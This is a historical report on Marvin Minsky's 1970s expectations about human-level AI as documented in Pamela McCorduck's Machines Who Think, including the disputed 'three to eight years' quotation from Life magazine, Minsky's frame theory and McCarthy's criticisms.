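# Marvin Minsky's forecasts of human-level AI in Pamela McCorduck's Machines Who Think

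## What is Machines Who Think, and what kind of record does it give?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. In 1956 he and John McCarthy organized the summer conference at Dartmouth College that historians usually treat as the start of the field. Three years later they started the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 1969 Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In the mid-1970s the writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed him at length on tape for *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of AI. The book is valuable as a longer record of Minsky's expectations because many people know them only through the forecast of "three to eight years" that Darrach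 (1970) attributed to him in *Life* magazine the same decade. The reliability of each passage depends on when Minsky spoke and who wrote the words down.

McCorduck (1940–2021) had a degree in English and had published two novels. She was not a scientist, but she had been in contact with the field since 1960 and had helped Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman with *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first collection of readings in AI. She then worked as Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford, where she got to know McCarthy in the mid-1960s. When she began the history, she was teaching English at the University of Pittsburgh, and her husband, Joseph Traub, headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University in the same city.

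### The terms, and the state of the field around 1975

In this report, human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks an ordinary adult can, so a program that beats every adult at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Writers have used other definitions, some much easier to satisfy, so each forecast has to appear alongside its author's own wording. A timeline is a forecast of when such a machine will arrive.

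In the 1970s most researchers worked in symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules as symbols and a program manipulates them. For example, a program that controls a mechanical arm might store the statement "block A is on block B" and a rule that the arm can lift a block only when nothing is on top of it. When told to lift B, the program finds that A is in the way and adds the subtask of moving A first. People can inspect each step, and every fact in the program's memory was either typed in by somebody or derived by the program. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) traces the theoretical case for this approach to Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon. Simon argued that computers store, copy, erase and compare symbols much as the human nervous system does, and that intelligence is therefore the work of a symbol system, whether a brain or a machine.

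A neural network consists of simple connected units and contains no such list of facts. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A training procedure feeds in examples and adjusts the strengths a little each time to reduce the error. The network stores what it has learned in these strengths, and nobody has written it down as a rule. Minsky had built a learning machine of this kind in 1951, and his doctoral dissertation was a mathematical model of certain functions of neurons. In 1969, however, he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of simple networks, and by McCorduck's account many people took the subject to be dead. It revived after 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to train networks with more layers.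 McCorduck therefore interviewed Minsky when symbolic AI had little competition.

AI programs at that time could play checkers and chess, and one had beaten the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a bitter critic of AI, at chess. DENDRAL, a program from Stanford, assisted organic chemists. Doctor turned a person's typed remarks back into questions, and in 1965 a visiting Soviet computer scientist confided in it about his family, although he knew it was a machine. At MIT, a computer with a video camera and an arm could pick up building blocks and move them about, and at the Stanford Research Institute the mobile robot Shakey planned its own route through a few prepared rooms. Other groups were working on written and spoken language and on the analysis of visual scenes. None of these programs could do another's job, and all of them lacked common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts that people use without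 noticing. Minsky proposed "frames" in 1974 as a way to supply it. Very little of this work had left the laboratory, and McCorduck closed her chapter on applications by remarking that nobody had yet had the resources to attempt a large-scale transfer into the field.

### How McCorduck made the book

McCorduck had the idea for the book in the summer of 1973, while she and Traub were staying at Stanford. She first considered a novel about the AI researchers she knew, then decided, wrongly, that a history would be easier because she could interview a few people and splice the interviews together. She needed the cooperation of McCarthy, who had named the field seventeen years before. He told her over lunch that it was too soon for any history of AI because the major ideas had not yet emerged, but he agreed to take part.

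The interviews followed in 1974 and 1975. SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in an online directory of archival collections, lists 36 scientists, including Minsky, Papert, McCarthy, Simon and Simon's collaborator Allen Newell. It also lists Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, who both wrote books criticizing the field's ambitions, and several members of the team that built Shakey.

It is less clear who paid for the book. SNAC credits a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a United States government agency. In *Pamela McCorduck*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, McCorduck recalled that the National Science Foundation and the military funders had been unwilling to help, and that a private grant finally came from Edward Fredkin, a wealthy MIT researcher who liked "crackpot ideas". Both accounts may be true, since a project of several years can have more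 than one funder. If her recollection is right, Fredkin helped pay for a book in which he was one of the 36 interviewees.

Most of the views Minsky expresses in *Machines Who Think* (1979) are four or five years older than the book. If he had told McCorduck in 1974 that something would take twenty years, the forecast would have run out in 1994, but a reader counting from publication would have given him until 1999. McCorduck taped what she calls numerous interviews with Minsky at MIT, and their conversations continued after 1975. Her journal for 7 February 1977 describes most of a day at his house in Brookline, where they talked about AI. Some of what she wrote about him may come from that later visit.

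### Whether the Minsky interview survives

McCorduck gave her transcripts and research material to the Carnegie Mellon archives in 1978, according to the university's obituary of her, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021). The SNAC description of the collection mentions only the interviews with Newell and Simon, and Aupperlee names the same two people when describing the audio cassettes. Anyone who starts from the catalogue might therefore conclude that Minsky's interview is not there.

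The better evidence, however, indicates that the Minsky interview survives, at least on paper. CHSTM's *Carnegie Mellon University*, a guide for visiting researchers from a consortium of history-of-science institutions, lists Minsky among the early interviews in the Pamela McCorduck Papers. In a footnote to her sentence about the Minsky tapes, McCorduck states that these and all her other interviews for the book are available in the university's archives. At least one historian has quoted in print from a transcript of a Minsky interview dated 12 October 1974. A cassette recording probably survives too, but this is less certain.

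Researchers may consult the archives under the university's access rules. They will probably have to travel to Pittsburgh or write to the archivists, because CHSTM's list of the main digitized collections includes the papers of Newell, Simon and Traub but not McCorduck's. In *Machines Who Think*, a web page about the book, McCorduck writes that the collection also holds working drafts of the manuscript, so a reader could trace a remark of Minsky's from the transcript through the drafts to the printed page.

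### Editions and chapters

W. H. Freeman published the 375-page *Machines Who Think* in 1979. A K Peters published a second edition in 2004, after Simon had urged McCorduck to bring the book back into print. McCorduck (2004) left the original text unchanged but added a foreword, two timelines, and an afterword of some 30,000 words on the quarter-century since the first edition. The reviewer in *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004) thought it brave to reprint a technical book unchanged after 25 years, particularly in a field with so many disappointed hopes. The main chapters of either edition are evidence about the 1970s, while the afterword is evidence about the years around 2003, so a citation to "McCorduck 2004" needs a chapter to show which period it refers to.

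*Machines Who Think* has fourteen chapters in five parts, and its table of contents includes a short summary of each chapter. Forecasts are most likely to appear in three chapters. Chapter 10, "Robotics and General Intelligence", covers the difficulty of general as opposed to special-purpose intelligence, and the "scurrilous publicity" that the robot Shakey attracted. Chapter 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", discusses whether artificial intelligence can really be created and, if so, whether it should be. Chapter 14, "Forging the Gods", ends with speculation about future directions. Chapter 9, on the quarrel with Dreyfus, is also worth checking because McCorduck's summary mentions "prophecies" along with the insults.

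### Quotation, paraphrase and memory

Machines Who Think presents Minsky's views in three forms, which differ in reliability. The most reliable is direct quotation from the tapes. The words are Minsky's and can be checked against the transcript, but McCorduck chose and cut the passages, and an answer may be printed without the question that prompted it.

McCorduck's paraphrases of Minsky are weaker evidence than direct quotations, because a "soon" or an "eventually" may be her word rather than his. She was also closer to the Carnegie Mellon group than to MIT. Simon often stopped at her house on his walk home for a glass of sherry and an hour or two of talk, whereas she admitted in her journal for July 1973 that she did not know enough about Minsky to judge him. Her summaries of his position are still useful evidence, but they should not be the basis for a claim about an exact number of years.

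Recollections written down decades later need the most care, even those in quotation marks. In the memoir, McCorduck quotes Minsky defending the slow pace of AI by saying, "Look how long physicists have been studying physics." She dates the remark only to "years ago". The quotation may be exact, or it may be the gist of something he said more than once.

McCorduck's late memory for dates was fallible. The 2004 foreword places McCarthy's emergency landing in Alaska, her favorite opening to the story of the book, in the early summer of 1974, but the memoir places it in 1973. The memoir also has her starting the Cambridge interviews, including Minsky's, in March 1975, five months after the date on the surviving transcript. She could be more dependable on substance. She remembered Minsky laughing, in the 1970s, that MIT and Carnegie Mellon had only seemed to go different ways and that both wanted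 to understand human intelligence. In the October 1974 transcript, 45 years earlier, Minsky makes more or less the same joke, saying that Newell and Simon had always pretended to be interested in how humans work and that "we have pretended that we didn't care very much about that". The journal entries reprinted in the memoir are more trustworthy than her unaided memory because she wrote them at the time.

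### What McCorduck herself believed

McCorduck's own expectations about AI may have coloured her paraphrases, and her later accounts of those expectations do not quite agree. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview she described herself as "a little skeptical" in those years. She said she did not know when she finished the book whether the researchers would succeed, and she called its final chapter "very wishy washy, frankly". In her memoir of the same year she says she was "agnostic" and unable to judge the scientific importance of the work, though she gave such exciting people the benefit of the doubt. But a few lines later she remembers sharing their unshakable optimism that AI would inevitably come, though nobody knew when and success was very far off.

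These statements are easier to reconcile if McCorduck was confident that artificial intelligence would be created some day but had no idea when. That seems to have been roughly her position, though her confidence may have grown in hindsight. The printed book supports the more cautious version of her view. In 1979 she still listed "Can artificial intelligence really be created?" among the questions of her second-last chapter, which directly follows three chapters on what the programs had already done.

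## How soon, and by what route, did Minsky expect human-level AI in the 1970s?

In the mid-1970s Minsky said much more about how to build an intelligent machine than about when one would exist. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes two passages of *Machines Who Think* relevant to when he expected one. In chapter 10, which dates from 1979, McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal of the *Life* article and denied the quotations in it. This is her narration, not an interview answer, and in it Minsky disowns one forecast without offering another. The second passage, from the 2004 edition, is a former student's memory of the mood in Minsky's laboratory. Neither passage contains a number of years that Minsky gave McCorduck as his own view.

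The book may well contain no such number. Minsky later claimed that around 1970 he thought an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and looked for early evidence that Minsky had held this view. The earliest he found was a 1981 article, in which Minsky took the figure from McCarthy. If Muehlhauser had noticed a clear statement in McCorduck's interviews, he would probably have used it, though he could have missed one if he only skimmed the book.

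McCarthy himself was giving a similar range by 1977. He told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. A range that wide is close to a refusal to forecast, but his remark does show that he thought AI lacked ideas more than money or engineering. Minsky may have agreed with him in 1974, but the 1981 article doesn't establish that he did.

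McCorduck recalls that Minsky compared AI with the long history of physics, then asked whether anyone thought the brain and mind were less complicated. Taken literally, the comparison also suggests a very long wait. But his retort is undated, and he may only have meant that critics should be patient.

We also can't infer Minsky's date from the views of the field as a whole, because researchers disagreed. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser reproduces, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked when there would be "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level". Of those who answered, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

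### The three-year milestones

Minsky did give dates for smaller goals. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) asked the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to continue funding the MIT laboratory. They listed "milestones" and wrote that they would be surprised if any took as much as three years, or until mid-1976.

Minsky and Papert were most firmly committed to a milestone in which a computer with a camera and a mechanical hand would repair a circuit board. Someone would tell it in ordinary English that the board probably had a defective diode, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and that it should check the part and replace it if necessary. The computer would have no diagram of the board, and the board would have no special marks. The speaker could use any wording that a real, "not particularly smart" human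 technician would accept as a clear instruction. Other milestones included a machine that could make a cup of instant coffee and a program that could describe a cartoon in words. They thought some of the milestones were much harder than the circuit board repair.

A machine that passed all of these tests would still fall far short of an ordinary adult's range of abilities, so the three years are not a timeline for human-level machine intelligence. Minsky and Papert also considered the size of the whole task. They imagined a reader asking whether tens, hundreds or millions of sub-problems remained before machines reached new levels of intelligence. They answered that intelligence had a large number of subsystems, but fewer than an Apollo mission had, and that the topics already considered in their laboratory were "a significant fraction of what is necessary".

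This passage is very optimistic, but it doesn't give a date. Minsky and Papert were comparing numbers of parts and said nothing about the time needed to build them, so the roughly eight years Apollo took to reach the moon shouldn't be read as their forecast for AI. The comparison is more useful for showing what kind of problem they took AI to be. The managers of a project like Apollo can list most of its parts at the start, even though it is enormous, while McCarthy's joke about Einsteins implies that AI still lacked some of its main ideas.

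The proposal was also a request for money at a difficult time. In his 1983 *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a preface to the laboratory's collected memos, Minsky recalled that the mood at ARPA had changed in the early 1970s, that funding had become harder to manage, and that the agency had even tried to influence the content of proposals. Minsky and Papert therefore had good reason to promise concrete results soon, but also some reason to be careful, because ARPA could check in 1976 whether a machine had repaired the circuit board.

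### From toy worlds to common sense

Minsky's view of intelligence as a long list of parts set him apart from his main colleagues. In her summary of chapter 10, McCorduck names two approaches to general intelligence. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver compared the present situation with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. McCarthy's Advice Taker was a plan for a program that would hold facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. Each relied on one general method that could be applied to any subject. Minsky and Papert mentioned neither approach, but they dismissed as a "chimera" the hope that a single powerful method or principle would produce intelligence the way Newton's laws produce elliptical orbits.

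This is compatible with the "general theory of intelligence" that Minsky mentioned to McCorduck in October 1974, because a general theory need not rest on a single principle. He was joking about pretending not to care how humans work, and the reason he gave was that it "wouldn't help much in getting a general theory of intelligence anyhow". The 1973 proposal also anticipates a general theory of the computations behind intelligent processes, to be reached by studying very specific tasks. Minsky and Papert were already working on the ideas that became *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which a mind consists of many small parts, none of them intelligent by itself.

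The argument for this route began with the laboratory's success with "mini-worlds", subjects so small that researchers could give a program nearly all the facts about them. The laboratory used mini-worlds because its working hypothesis was that researchers had to find out how to make a machine understand anything at all before it could understand English. The best example was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could discuss a simulated table of colored blocks in English and move the blocks on request. If a user referred to "it", the program could often identify the block, because it kept track of where every block was and what it had just done with them.

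Ordinary conversation has no such boundary. Minsky and Papert observed that scientists collect knowledge about astronomy or bridges in handbooks and teach it in schools, but that much other knowledge goes unrecorded because "everyone knows it anyway". Their example was knowing that an overfull box can be rearranged or have something taken out. Programmers could not copy this knowledge into a machine because no handbook contained it.

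They agreed that the objection that a computer ought to pick up such things informally, as people do, was "certainly true in some sense". But they thought researchers could not even say clearly what the machine was supposed to learn until they had described the knowledge and the process of acquiring it more precisely. Minsky therefore put the question of how to represent common-sense knowledge before the question of how to learn it.

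Children's stories were a good test because they are simple in every other way. Eugene Charniak was working on them at the laboratory in 1973, and Minsky later used a two-sentence example in *Understanding Words*, a section of *The Society of Mind*: "Mary was invited to Jack's party. She wondered if he would like a kite." Asked what the kite is for, most people say it is a birthday present for Jack, though the story mentions neither a birthday nor a present. A program could analyze the grammar of both sentences perfectly and still be unable to explain why the second follows the first.

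### How a frame fills the gap

In the 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert wrote of "scenarios", large structures that would describe how things usually happen, but they admitted that the theories did not yet have an adequate formal language. Minsky (1974) gave the idea its best-known form in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. A frame is a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. A person or program that meets a new situation selects a frame from memory and changes its details to fit. The frame also includes information about how to use it and what is likely to happen next.

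Minsky presented this as a move away from two traditions, behaviorist psychology and the logical school of AI. He thought both tried to represent knowledge as a collection of "separate, simple fragments". With fragments, a program might store thousands of true statements about kites, for instance that they need wind, have strings and get stuck in trees, but it would still have to find the one or two that help with the story. A frame stores together the facts that people usually need at the same time.

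*Understanding Stories*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, follows the example through. The word "invited" and the word "party" call up a frame for party invitations, which has slots for the things that such an occasion normally involves. In simplified form the reader's frame looks like this:

| Slot | Default value | What the story supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A birthday | Only the word "party" |
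| Host | A child | Jack |
| Guest | A child | Mary |
| Present | A toy that will please the host | A kite |

After the first sentence, the slot for the present is still open, because a guest has to bring something. Its default value is a toy, the most usual present for a child, so the reader expects a toy until the story mentions something that fits better. The second sentence mentions a kite, which is a kind of toy. "He" fits Jack, and wondering whether he would like it fits the requirement that a present should please the host. The reader therefore puts the kite in the slot and understands that it is meant as the present.

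The story never confirms that the party is for a birthday, but the reader keeps assuming it by default. If a third sentence mentioned that Jack had just moved into a new house, the reader could replace "birthday" with "housewarming" and keep the rest of the frame. Default values are attractive mainly because they let a program draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it later without starting again.

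The example starts with the right frame already in place, so it leaves out the hardest step, which is choosing that frame. The word "party" can also mean a political party or one side of a contract. A program with ten thousand frames would need a quick way to choose among them, and somebody would have to write them all. Minsky acknowledged in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* that he was "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory" and that the paper raised more questions than it answered. McCorduck reports that Newell, Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon made a related criticism of Minsky's theories, that a theory needed experimental evidence to support or refine it.

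Minsky was rather casual about the paper. In the 1983 preface he recalled that everybody had called the idea obvious when he first explained it, and that he wrote it down only because he happened to meet someone who disliked it.

### McCarthy's comments on the "Future Study" paper

By 1976 Minsky was writing a paper on the prospects of AI for what McCarthy called "the Future Study". Judging by the dates, it may be an early version of his chapter in *The Computer Age: A Twenty-Year View* (1979), an MIT collection on the decades ahead. According to comments and a covering letter to Minsky that McCarthy drafted in September 1976, the paper had two main parts, a history of ideas in AI and a discussion of how to represent knowledge. It also touched on creativity and on the robots and computers of science fiction.

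McCarthy accepted the events in Minsky's history but was "somewhat doubtful about the picture of steady progress". He wrote that researchers had so far solved only miniature versions of their problems, and that the solutions had not led to a convincing theory of the phenomena. He expected that they would have to keep solving the same problems again until they had such a theory. If McCarthy was right, the laboratory had made much less progress than Minsky and Papert supposed in 1973. A program that understands sentences about blocks, for example, might have to be redesigned for a larger world before it could be part of a machine that understands English.

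McCarthy's criticism was friendly. He distinguished himself from "hostile critics" such as Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and James Lighthill, whose 1973 report had damaged British support for AI, and he regarded the slow progress as normal for such a difficult scientific problem. As the leading advocate of formal logic in AI, he also had his own reasons to want a stricter theory than Minsky offered.

McCarthy's remarks on creativity show what he thought was still missing. If two corner squares of the same color are removed from a checkerboard, the rest cannot be covered with dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. Every domino covers one white and one black square, but if the missing corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain. The proof is short once somebody thinks of counting colors, but the problem is stated in terms of shapes, without that hint. McCarthy called this "easy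 creativity" and thought that AI had to study it scientifically, beginning with a logical account of which ideas are immediately available to a problem solver.

Minsky seems to have written little about the future in his draft. McCarthy complained in the covering letter that Minsky had promised in his first sentence to discuss the problems and promises of AI and had then forgotten to do so. He also thought it inadequate to recount the opinions of science fiction writers. One of the topics was the "HAL scenario", named after the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film on which Minsky had been a consultant. McCarthy replied that writers need a conflict between roughly equal opponents, and that this distorts their ideas of what machines would be like. He thought the practical rule was to keep a poorly understood program out of any position where its actions could cause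 a disaster, and to let it give advice instead. He did not dispute any forecast of a date, as he might have done if the draft had contained a bold one.

### Confidence at the laboratory, and its fading

Danny Hillis, who later founded the computer company Thinking Machines, first visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974, the year of at least one of Minsky's interviews with McCorduck. Hillis recalled finding AI in a state of "explosive growth" and wondering whether general-purpose intelligence could be far off, in a passage from the 2004 edition of her book that Muehlhauser quotes. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder. Researchers had invented many new principles and powerful methods, but they did not seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", he said. McCarthy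 had written something similar in 1976.

Hillis told this story again in 2016, without the disappointment, in the filmed Web of Stories interview *The evolution of artificial intelligence*. He called the period "kind of the golden age of AI" and remembered a feeling that "if we just worked on it a bit harder, everything would just work." Both versions are memories from long afterwards and describe the general mood of the laboratory. A student who wondered in 1974 whether general intelligence could be far off may have got the idea from Minsky or from other students.

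Minsky evidently stayed enthusiastic about the field through the harder years. In the 1983 preface he wrote that the problems already in clear view could fill another hundred years. He meant this as encouragement, since he called the challenges "more delicious than ever before". He did not say how many of the problems would have to be solved before a machine matched a person.

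## Did Minsky say that human-level AI was three to eight years away?

Minsky probably did not make this forecast in the form that *Life* printed, although the evidence is not conclusive. It appeared in Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot in California, in the issue of 20 November 1970. *Life* (1970), a general-interest picture magazine, advertised the article on its contents page as "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". Darrach wrote mainly about Shakey, but he took many of his boldest predictions from people at Project MAC, the MIT research program to which Minsky belonged.

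### What Darrach printed

In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach writes that Minsky recently told him, "with quiet certitude", that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself and reach genius level within a few months. A few months later, its powers would be "incalculable". Three to eight years from 1970 is 1973 to 1978.

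The tasks on this list are demanding. To grease a car, a machine needs eyes and hands, and to play office politics, it has to work out what other people want and what they are hiding. So the forecast can't be defended as a claim about something easier than human-level AI.

Darrach says he checked the prediction with other researchers, whom he does not name. Many thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common remark was "give us 15 years", which would have meant about 1985. He reports that they all agreed such a machine would come, but later in the article he mentions computer experts who seriously doubted that circuitry would ever reproduce the finer processes of the human mind. Most respondents to the 1972 survey expected the wait to be longer than 15 years.

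Darrach's own predictions were just as optimistic. He wrote that chess programs would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. He also thought Shakey's builders could teach it to recognize a familiar face "merely by adding a few equations".

The article describes Minsky's work more soberly. That fall, Minsky and Papert had started a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took "a page of instructions" to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. The word "had" can mean "owned" or "ate", and a child picks the right meaning without noticing the other. Programs of the time lacked the knowledge to do this, and Darrach admits that computers were "still in nursery school" when it came to ordinary language.

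The project fits awkwardly with the forecast. If everything had gone to plan, a computer would have understood nursery rhymes in the fall of 1972, leaving about a year to progress to Shakespeare before the earliest date forecast. Minsky might have expected progress to speed up sharply once machines could learn for themselves, but it is hard to see how he could have been calmly certain of it. By 1973, the earliest year forecast, he and Papert were telling ARPA that a robot should be able to make instant coffee within three years. By then he had either given up the *Life* timetable or never held it.

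### The denials

In chapter 10 of *Machines Who Think*, which Muehlhauser quotes, McCorduck reports that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies". She relies mainly on Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach. Raphael said Darrach's apparent sincerity and interest had completely fooled the team. Darrach then described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the team was changing computer systems during his visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael added that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

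Raphael worked at the Stanford Research Institute and doesn't claim to have heard Darrach's conversation with Minsky at MIT. He had also been Minsky's doctoral student, so he was not a neutral observer. His statement is good evidence about how Darrach treated the Shakey team, but only indirect evidence about Minsky's quotation.

McCorduck writes that Minsky produced his long rebuttal because he was "so exercised" by the article. She doesn't specify which quotations he denied, and Darrach quotes him directly at least nine times. Some of the other remarks could have caused him more immediate trouble than the forecast. In one, Minsky says he has repeatedly warned people at the Pentagon that "we are getting into very dangerous country", but that they don't seem to understand. The Pentagon was paying for much of his research, so he would have had a strong motive to disown that remark whether or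 not he had made it.

Muehlhauser quotes a passage from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, in which Crevier writes that Minsky "vehemently denied" the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. Crevier may have learned this from Minsky, so his account is not necessarily independent evidence. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

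The timing counts in Minsky's favor. If Crevier is right, Minsky rejected the forecast at least two years before the earliest date it gave for human-level AI, so he was not disowning a prediction that had already failed. He could still have said something rash to a friendly reporter and regretted it after his colleagues read it. But an immediate written protest deserves more weight than a denial that surfaced only in the 1990s.

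The rebuttal should show which quotations Minsky rejected, and perhaps what he thought he had told Darrach. Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anybody had a copy, and none seems to have appeared online since. McCorduck's papers at Carnegie Mellon would be a sensible place to look, because she knew enough about the rebuttal to describe it as long.

### What Darrach's errors show

The article contains several indisputable mistakes. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and misspells the name of the robot Shakey throughout. He claims that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth and could decide to lay plank bridges over crevices. According to Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also gives Minsky's age as 42, though Minsky had turned 43 in August. That may be another mistake, or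 the interview may have taken place at least three months before publication.

These errors show that Darrach was careless with names and far too impressed by the technology, but not that he invented quotations. A reporter who gets Turing's first name wrong can still quote people accurately.

Raphael's complaint about the demonstration is more damaging. Darrach's article opens with a scientist typing an order for the robot to push a block off a platform. The robot finds the right room, pushes a ramp against the platform, rolls up and knocks the block off. Darrach describes getting gooseflesh as he watched, but if Raphael is right, he saw none of this.

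The task was real, however. According to *1967*, an entry on Shakey in an online history of early robots, the Stanford Research Institute recorded the robot doing almost exactly this on 7 October 1969, in response to the order "push the box off the platform". The entry, which cites Raphael's 1976 book *The Thinking Computer* for the machine's history, reports that the team finished a first version late in 1969 and a second by the end of 1971, and in between replaced practically everything except the vehicle. This fits Raphael's explanation of why there was nothing to show Darrach in 1970, although both accounts come from Raphael. Darrach may have seen a film of the 1969 run, or read a description of it, and then written as if he had been there.

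If so, Darrach embellished a real event, and he could have done the same with Minsky's remarks. Perhaps Minsky gave a few years as the earliest conceivable date, or as the time needed for some smaller goal, and Darrach turned it into a confident forecast of human-level AI. This is guesswork, but it would explain why the passage combines a definite timetable with ideas about self-improving machines that run through the rest of the article. It also fits Raphael's phrase "out of context" better than Minsky's "made up". The forecasts Minsky published under his own name were optimistic too, but they allowed much longer than eight years, with a lifetime in 1961 and a generation in 1967.

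### The memory of "four to four hundred years"

Minsky claimed in the same 1997 interview that he had expected a wait of four to four hundred years. He said that he had "believed in realism" and credited the range to McCarthy, who had made it conditional on really hard work. The interview, "Scientist on the Set", is a chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

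The dates don't support him very well, since the earliest such statements Muehlhauser could find are McCarthy's from 1977 and Minsky's from 1981. In 1978 McCarthy also gave a range of five to 500 years for domestic robots. McCarthy had apparently been much more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

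McCarthy may therefore have widened his range only after the disappointments of the following years, and Minsky may have attributed to his younger self an opinion he formed later. Minsky may also have been just as uncertain in 1970 and borrowed McCarthy's later joke to describe that uncertainty. Muehlhauser allows that the two men might have held similar views in 1970 but says he can't be sure.

Minsky made two separate claims in 1997, that Darrach invented the quotation and that he himself had expected human-level AI to take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Doubts about the second claim don't refute the first, because Minsky could have misremembered his old forecast and still been right that he never spoke the quoted sentence. The two forecasts also overlap, since a range of four to four hundred years includes eight. But someone who believed in that range could not honestly say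 "we will have" human-level AI within eight years.

### Who said that computers might keep us as pets?

Another famous remark comes from Darrach's article. He quotes Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," Minsky supposedly added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

McCorduck connects the idea with someone else, Edward Fredkin. In her 2019 memoir she writes that "more than forty years ago" Fredkin, then at MIT, expected mature AIs to find humans dull and thought that they might keep us as pets. In *Life*, people become pets for a different reason, because they have lost a struggle for control. The boredom does match what Fredkin told McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*. He imagined two machines exchanging more utterances during a visitor's greeting than all the people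 who ever lived had produced in their lives, and he doubted that such machines would have much to say to us.

McCorduck doesn't deny that Minsky said it too. Fredkin and Minsky were colleagues, and one could easily have picked up the joke from the other. Darrach could also have heard it from somebody else at Project MAC and attributed it to Minsky, the best-known man there. The *Life* version was published nearly half a century before the memoir, but in an article whose quotations Minsky disputed. Without the rebuttal, nobody can tell whether he objected to this one. It is safest to say only that *Life* attributed the remark to Minsky in 1970, and that McCorduck remembered a similar one from Fredkin.

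### The forecast without the denial

Both remarks still circulate as Minsky's own words. The *Marvin Minsky* page of Boys Who Cried AI, a website that keeps score of AI predictions, presents the first sentence of the forecast as a direct quotation from an interview in *Life*. The site has no particular authority, but its entry is typical of how people now encounter the forecast. The entry gives 1978 as the predicted date of arrival and marks the case as closed, correctly explaining that no machine with general intelligence existed by then. It doesn't mention that Minsky denied the quotation.

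The entry also states that the forecast relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI. That may fairly describe the field's hopes in 1970, but Darrach printed no argument from Minsky for the timetable. Even if the quotation is genuine, it doesn't explain why he would have chosen three to eight years.

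## How do these views compare with Minsky's other statements and with what happened?

In the 1960s Minsky twice forecast, in words he never disowned, that machines might match or overtake people within a few decades. The more confident of these forecasts failed. From the early 1980s he mostly avoided dates and kept naming common sense as the obstacle. He was largely right about that, but neural networks, in which he had little faith, eventually overcame that obstacle after being trained on huge amounts of text.

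### What he said in the 1960s

Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime" machines "may surpass us in general intelligence." Muehlhauser, who quotes the remark, notes that Minsky was 33. Minsky added that he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" and believed that Simon and his colleagues were too. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) quotes another 1961 statement, in which Minsky said the world was "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and might dominate.

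John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was not convinced. At a panel discussion the same year, he lectured on the limitations of computers after admitting that he was no expert on them. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because he was judging by the machines and habits of the day. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point.

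Minsky then made a different argument, based on the IBM 704, a large scientific computer of the 1950s. He said that in two years people had learned to solve problems on it that were ten times as difficult. He doubted that a 704 with a bigger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but he thought it possible. He was also ready to bet that the right program would let it read printed letters, and eventually handwriting, faster than a human. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" He wondered whether he would live that long.

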